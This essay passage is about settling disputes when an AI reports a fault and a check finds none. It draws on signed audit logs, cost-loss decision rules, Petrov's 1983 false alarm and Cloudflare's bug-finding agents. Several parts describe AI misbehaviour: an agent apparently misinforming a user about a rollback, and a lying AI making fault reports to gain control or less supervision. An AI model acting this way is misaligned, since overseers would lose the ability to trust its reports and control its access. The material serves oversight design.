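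Suppose a server has 10 units of storage and promises 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a reasonable reply. The server could keep two logs, one for each client, that both look correct. But the clients pass the signed hashes to other computers, which PeerReview calls witnesses, and the witnesses require the server to produce a single log that matches all the hashes. If the server cannot produce one, its signatures prove it faulty. If it can, a witness feeds the recorded requests to a correct copy of the server's software. The copy would not promise the second client 5 units, so its output differs from the log, and the witness can show the signed log to anyone as proof.

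The same log protects a server that works correctly from a false accusation, because its replies will match those of the copy and nobody can forge its signature. If a computer does not answer, PeerReview labels it only "suspected", since its network may be slow, and the computer can clear itself by answering.

These guarantees require every faulty computer to have at least one sound witness. If at most 100 of 1,000 computers are faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to make this certain. If the faulty computers are spread at random, six witnesses each are enough for a 99.9% chance that every computer has at least one sound witness.

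Some faults leave no proof in the logs. An overheating processor goes unnoticed if it does not affect any messages. A fault that only other faulty computers observe can stay hidden if they conceal it. A weather station may report a light breeze as a gale, and its log will then show a gale. Haeberlen and colleagues note that detecting this would take other evidence, such as readings from a nearby station or a satellite image. An AI that misreads a pump's gauge presents the same problem.

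Signed votes can also identify culprits when a group reaches two opposite decisions. Suppose a group of 3*f* + 1 units can tolerate *f* faulty ones and needs 2*f* + 1 signed votes for a decision. If two opposite decisions both get enough votes, at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 units must have signed both. In a group of seven, which can tolerate two faulty units, each decision needs five votes, so at least three units voted both ways. If the rules forbid that, those units are provably faulty. Some blockchains fine participants on this basis. Protocols that let units change their votes between rounds need extra records to distinguish permitted changes from contradictions. If the group never reaches a decision, as in most of the failures that Berdoz and colleagues observed among language models, there may be no contradictory votes to find.

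### Applying this to AI agents

The software that runs an AI agent could keep a similar log of the agent's commands, the results it received and its messages to the user. If an agent blames a disk error for a missed deadline, the log would show whether it had tested the disk and what result it got. Ideally, the testing tool would sign its own results. The agent should not be able to write to the log directly or use the signing keys, because an entry that was false when written would pass every later check for tampering.

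Replaying an agent's log is harder than replaying a server's. Haeberlen and colleagues assume that a correct computer always gives the same output for the same inputs, but a language model's answer can vary even when its inputs don't, so an honest agent could fail the replay. One solution is to treat the model's recorded answers as inputs and replay only the ordinary software around it. This would show whether that software ran the commands the model wrote, but not whether the commands were sensible.

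To judge an agent's choices, a team needs explicit rules, such as a ban on deleting production data. An agent can obey such rules and still defeat their purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their example is a storage network that lets users decide how much space to contribute. If zero is allowed, an audit of the logs will find no violation by a user who contributes nothing.

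A log records what an agent did, but not what it believed. In the Replit case, a complete log could show whether the agent had tried a rollback before telling Jason Lemkin that one would not work. If the agent had read that a rollback was available, its statement would look more like a lie, but it could still have misunderstood or lost track of what it read. Investigators would then need the tests for deception, and the log would let them give a fresh copy of the agent exactly what the first one had read.

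A lack of proof is not always suspicious. An honest AI may be unable to reproduce an intermittent fault, and HAL could not have demonstrated a failure that was still three days away.

Demonstrating that there is no fault is rarely possible, because there are usually too many cases to test. A program that takes one byte as input has only 256 possible inputs, but one that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the stated property, and only if the compiler and the hardware work as assumed. An AI that reports no fault in a pump or a disk can usually offer only a signed record of its tests, which others can use to work out which faults the tests would have detected.

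## Acting before the dispute is settled

Deciding whether a fault exists is different from deciding what to do about it. In the worked example, where the AI reported a fault and a check found nothing, the probability of a fault was 8.5%. The report was probably a false alarm, but an operator might still be right to switch to the spare pump, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

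### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the fault is real, and the probability of a fault is *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *C* < *pL*, which means

*p* > *C*/*L*.

With a loss of 100 and a probability of 8.5%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 8.5. A precaution that costs 5 is justified, but one that costs 20 is not. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, *L* is 50 and the threshold probability for a cost of 5 rises from 5% to 10%. This is above 8.5%, so the precaution is no longer justified.

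Weather forecasters have long used this rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Each call for help costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false, even though he and the villagers did the right thing each time.

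The rule minimises the average cost, which is not always what matters most. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly cost is lowest when the warning system raises false alarms on about 8% of safe days. The best rate for limiting the cost of an unusually bad month is 23%. An operator who could not survive a loss of 100 may therefore be right to pay 20 for a precaution when the probability of that loss is 8.5%.

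### When another check is worth its price

Another check is worth running only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose a second checker also misses 30% of faults and passes 95% of sound items, and its errors are independent of the first checker's. It will report a fault 10.5% of the time, and that report raises the probability of a fault to 57%. If it reports no fault, the probability falls to 2.8%.

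If the precaution costs 20 and there is no second check, the operator should skip it, at an average cost of 8.5. With the check, the operator takes the precaution only if the checker finds something, which costs 0.105 × 20, or 2.1, on average. The checker also misses a real fault in 2.55% of all cases, which adds 2.55. The total is about 4.7, so the check is worth up to 3.8.

| Cost of precaution | Best choice without the check | Average cost without it | Average cost with it | Most the check is worth |
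|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | take it | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | skip it | 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 60 | skip it | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The operator can skip the second check when its result wouldn't change the decision. A precaution that costs 1 is worth taking even after a second clean result, and one that costs 60 isn't worth taking even if the second checker finds a fault. Rerunning the same broken test set is also worthless.

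These figures assume that nothing goes wrong during the check. If a real fault had a 50% chance of causing the loss before the result arrived, checking first would cost about 5.9 on average, not counting the cost of the check itself. The operator should then immediately take the precaution that costs 5. If the precaution is easy to undo, the operator can take it first and run the check afterwards.

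### When the precaution is what a liar wants

The simple rule treats a false report as a waste of *C* and nothing more. But a lying AI may have made the report in order to bring about the precaution. If *d* is the probability that the report is a lie, and *D* is the extra harm that the precaution would do in that case, the precaution is worth taking when

*pL* > *C* + *dD*.

In the earlier illustration, where one false report in 20 was a lie, the probability of deception after one clean check was 4.6%. At that probability, a precaution that costs 5 is worth taking only if *D* is below about 76. Switching to a spare pump easily meets that condition, but giving the AI direct control of the plant's valves might not.

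The value of *d* also depends on what the operator does. If fault reports regularly win an AI more access or less supervision, training or its own planning may lead it to make more of them. It is therefore better to choose precautions that would give a liar nothing. Suppose an AI reports that the software monitoring a pump has failed:

| Precaution | What a lying AI would gain | Can the operator undo it? |
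|---|---|---|
| Have a technician read the gauges | nothing | yes |
| Switch to a pump that the AI does not control | nothing, unless it wanted the first pump idle | yes |
| Turn off the monitor | less supervision | yes, but not what happened in the meantime |
| Give the AI control of the valves | control | access yes, its actions perhaps not |
| Wipe the monitor and its records | loss of evidence | no |

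A technician watching the gauges protects the pump about as well as the AI could, so the operator has little reason to accept the riskier options. When no safe precaution exists, the operator should ask for much stronger evidence before taking an irreversible one.

In the reverse dispute, where the AI reports no fault and a check finds one, a lying AI would want the operator to do nothing, so the extra harm *D* counts against inaction. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe a similar problem with a proposal for the United States to send Russia its missile-warning data. They doubted that Russian leaders would trust American data during an American surprise attack, when the United States would benefit from sending a false all-clear.

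### HAL's proposed test

HAL's proposal to put the AE-35 unit back and let it fail would test the prediction more conclusively than any bench test. The crew would also leave the unit in service if they ignored HAL, so the risk of failure is the same, but in the test they can prepare for it. Suppose an unexpected loss of the antenna would do 100 units of harm and a short interruption with a spare ready would do 5. At a failure probability of 8.5%, the expected harm falls from 8.5 to about 0.4. This makes the test worthwhile if the crew can replace the unit quickly and do not need the antenna in the meantime, conditions that testing a parachute in the same way would not meet.

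The AI that made the report must also be unable to interfere with the test, unlike in the novel, where HAL controlled the antenna. If an AI says a disk is failing, an operator could copy the data elsewhere, remove the AI's access to the disk, and run the disk under a normal load until the deadline.

### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch in the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The system then reported four more launches, and the computers changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike".

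According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the computers automatically sent the alarm Petrov received to the next command centre, and it seems to have gone all the way to the General Staff. Popular accounts often suggest that Petrov kept it from his superiors, but his contribution was to report that he considered it false. His crew had checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch.

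*32 years ago, this man saved the world*, an Associated Press interview in The Times of Israel, adds that Petrov was influenced by the lack of confirmation from ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would probably have shown nothing by the time he decided, even if the missiles were real. Forden and colleagues explain that the radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, while the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning. Petrov reached his judgment less than five minutes after the alert began, according to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001).

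His other reasons were better. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension between the two countries, and that the United States would not begin one with only five missiles. The satellite system had entered service less than a year earlier, and he knew it had flaws. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly.

Petrov told the Associated Press, "I was only 50/50", and gave the BBC the same odds. He felt relief only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed. He therefore gave his superiors a firmer verdict than he believed. In most disputes it would be better to report the probability and let the decision-maker weigh it, though Petrov could not know how his superiors would react to even odds of a nuclear attack.

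It is doubtful whether Petrov's call prevented a war. The BBC describes a Soviet retaliatory strike as almost certain if he had reported an attack. But Podvig, on his website Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), counts at least three levels of command above Petrov that would have assessed the alarm, and argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on its territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that leaders would have waited for the radars. Podvig and Dvorkin disagree about what confirmation the leaders needed, but both say a satellite alarm was not enough. Podvig gives the most detailed account of the procedure, although he acknowledges that few documents survive and much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

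By his account, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command" that night. This command made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. Separating preparation from launch lets people act on weak evidence without doing something they cannot take back. At even odds of an attack, preparing to respond could be sensible, but launching missiles would not be.

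An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues think high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor, because the sun, the satellite and an American missile base were almost in line.

### Two kinds of sensor

The United States tries to prevent such errors from leading to a launch by requiring two different sources to confirm an attack, a practice called dual phenomenology. According to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, these are mainly infrared satellites and radar. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and the radar detects radio waves reflected by the missile. Sunlit clouds can imitate the heat but would not produce a missile's radar track.

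Requiring both sensors to detect an attack, like requiring a panel to be unanimous, reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. It also delays the decision, because waiting for the radars would use up roughly half of the 30 minutes' warning that the Soviet satellites were meant to provide.

The two sources have to stay separate until somebody compares them. In November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into an American warning computer simulated all the signals of a Soviet attack. Forden and colleagues report that leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Richter and Tom warn that software that combines data from several sensors into one verdict can make this comparison harder. They suspect China is relying on such software instead of a strict two-sensor rule, but their evidence is mostly published research, not knowledge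 of China's procedures.

A vibration sensor and a flow meter could play the same roles for an AI's report about a pump. Requiring both is reasonable before an expensive, irreversible step, such as scrapping the pump, but would be too strict for a cheap precaution, such as sending someone to look.

The US military makes a similar distinction in missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 military instruction that may since have been replaced. The instruction leaves little room for error in warnings that could lead to a nuclear response. For short-range missiles aimed at troops, it prioritizes speed, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Troops have only minutes to respond, and taking cover unnecessarily does little harm.

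### What repeated false alarms do

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately, but people remember earlier ones. In an experiment published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants alarms of varying reliability. About 90% of participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. This is a poor strategy when responding takes little effort. If a quarter of alarms are real and ignoring a real one is ten times as bad as responding, people should respond to every alarm rather than only a quarter of them.

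In a later experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Both experiments used artificial tasks, so they do not show how quickly an engineer would stop reading an AI's reports.

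Roulston and Smith calculated what a forecaster should do if false alarms reduce compliance. Suppose forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability needed to issue it, so that 20% comply if the forecaster warns at 20%. The best threshold for a precaution that costs almost nothing is then about 58%, compared with nearly zero if everyone always complied. But they assumed this relationship instead of measuring it. When they made high-probability forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%.

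Losing trust can also be reasonable. Podvig thinks the Soviet warning system's history of false alarms made its operators readier to dismiss new alarms, which reduced the danger in 1983. Dismissing alarms would have been harmful in a real attack, however. Distrust can also persist after an AI's reports have improved, as curl's experience shows.

For an organisation that uses AI to look for bugs, the more immediate problem is the demand on reviewers' time. The internet company Cloudflare ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, writes in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words such as "possibly" vastly outnumber the solid ones. Bourzikas considers this reasonable for exploring code but "ruinous" for a queue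 of reports that people must review. Mythos produced fewer hedged findings than earlier models and often supplied working demonstrations, which made its findings quicker to assess.

Cloudflare still sets its tools to over-report so they miss less. A second agent, with a different prompt and model, then tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report findings of its own. Cloudflare says this removes much of the noise and works far better than telling one agent to be careful, but it gives no error rates.

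In an invented example, 1,000 findings include 20 real bugs, and a person needs half an hour to review each finding. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or 25 hours per real bug. If such a filter removes 80% of the false findings and 10% of the real ones, reviewers have 214 findings left and spend about 6 hours per real bug. They never see the other two real bugs, so somebody should occasionally examine a sample of what the filter rejected.

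### Punishing or tolerating false alarms

An organisation can reduce false alarms by punishing them, but reporters may then keep quiet about real faults. If it tolerates them, it may exhaust its reviewers. The size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one. Suppose a reporter gains *R* for reporting a real fault, loses *F* for a false alarm and gets nothing for silence. Reporting pays when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

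*p* > *F*/(*R* + *F*).

If a review costs 5 and finding a real fault is worth 100, the organisation should want every report with more than a 5% chance of being right. A reward of 19 for a correct report and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one would set the reporter's threshold at 5%. If the reward and penalty were equal, the reporter would stay silent below 50%, and the organisation would not hear about a fault with a probability of 8.5%. With no penalty, the reporter would gain from reporting however weak the evidence.

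A better method is to ask for a probability and score it. If the reporter states a probability *q*, the penalty could be (1 − *q*)² if the fault is real and *q*² if it is not. The average penalty is lowest when *q* is what the reporter believes. For example, a reporter that believes the probability is 8.5% can expect a penalty of 0.08 for stating it and 0.74 for claiming 90%. This rewards an AI for honest uncertainty, but only if somebody eventually learns whether the fault was real. It also won't deter an AI from exaggerating if it gains more from the precaution than it loses in the score.

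Some organisations demand proof instead. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, has tightened its definition of a complete bug report after a surge in AI-assisted submissions. It accepts AI-assisted findings but expects the sender to have reproduced them and to include a working demonstration. Some other companies have closed their reward programmes. GitHub's approach leaves most of the checking to the sender, which is fair when a demonstration is easy to produce. But it may exclude real reports of intermittent faults, so an organisation could keep a separate, slower queue for serious claims that nobody can yet demonstrate.

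Investigators can also penalize the wrong person. After the 1983 alarm, Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed that investigators wanted to blame him for the system's flaws. An officer who saw this might reasonably conclude that confirming the next alarm was safer than questioning it. Investigators should therefore treat an honest mistake differently from a lie, and let a reporter withdraw a report without penalty as soon as it finds the error.

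### What to record

Petrov's logbook was a poor reason to punish him, but records do matter. Podvig notes that the lack of systematic records of nuclear incidents limits what institutions can learn from them. Cloudflare has its agents submit findings in a fixed format, so that staff can search and count them. For each dispute, a team should record:

- the AI's original report, its stated probability, and the version of the model;
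- what the checker did, which faults the check could have detected, and whether the checker had seen the AI's report;
- the probability, cost and loss that the team used in its decision;
- the precaution it took, and anything the precaution gave the AI;
- the eventual ground truth, how and when somebody established it, or the fact that nobody did;
- the cause of the disagreement, such as an honest error or a broken test set.

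A successful precaution can make it hard to tell whether the AI's warning was correct. If a technician replaces a pump and nothing fails, the warning may look like a false alarm, although the old pump might have broken the next day. The team should keep the old pump and test it or take it apart. If that is impossible, the team should record the outcome as unknown, because counting it as a false alarm would make the AI look less accurate than it is.

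With enough resolved cases, the team can replace its assumptions with its own figures. Suppose it follows up 60 disputes in which the AI reported a fault and the check found nothing, and 9 of the faults prove real. The estimated probability that such a fault is real rises from 8.5% to 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 26%. For similar reports, a precaution that costs 10 to prevent a loss of 100 would now be justified. One that costs 20 would still not be, although the interval is wide enough that more cases could change the answer.
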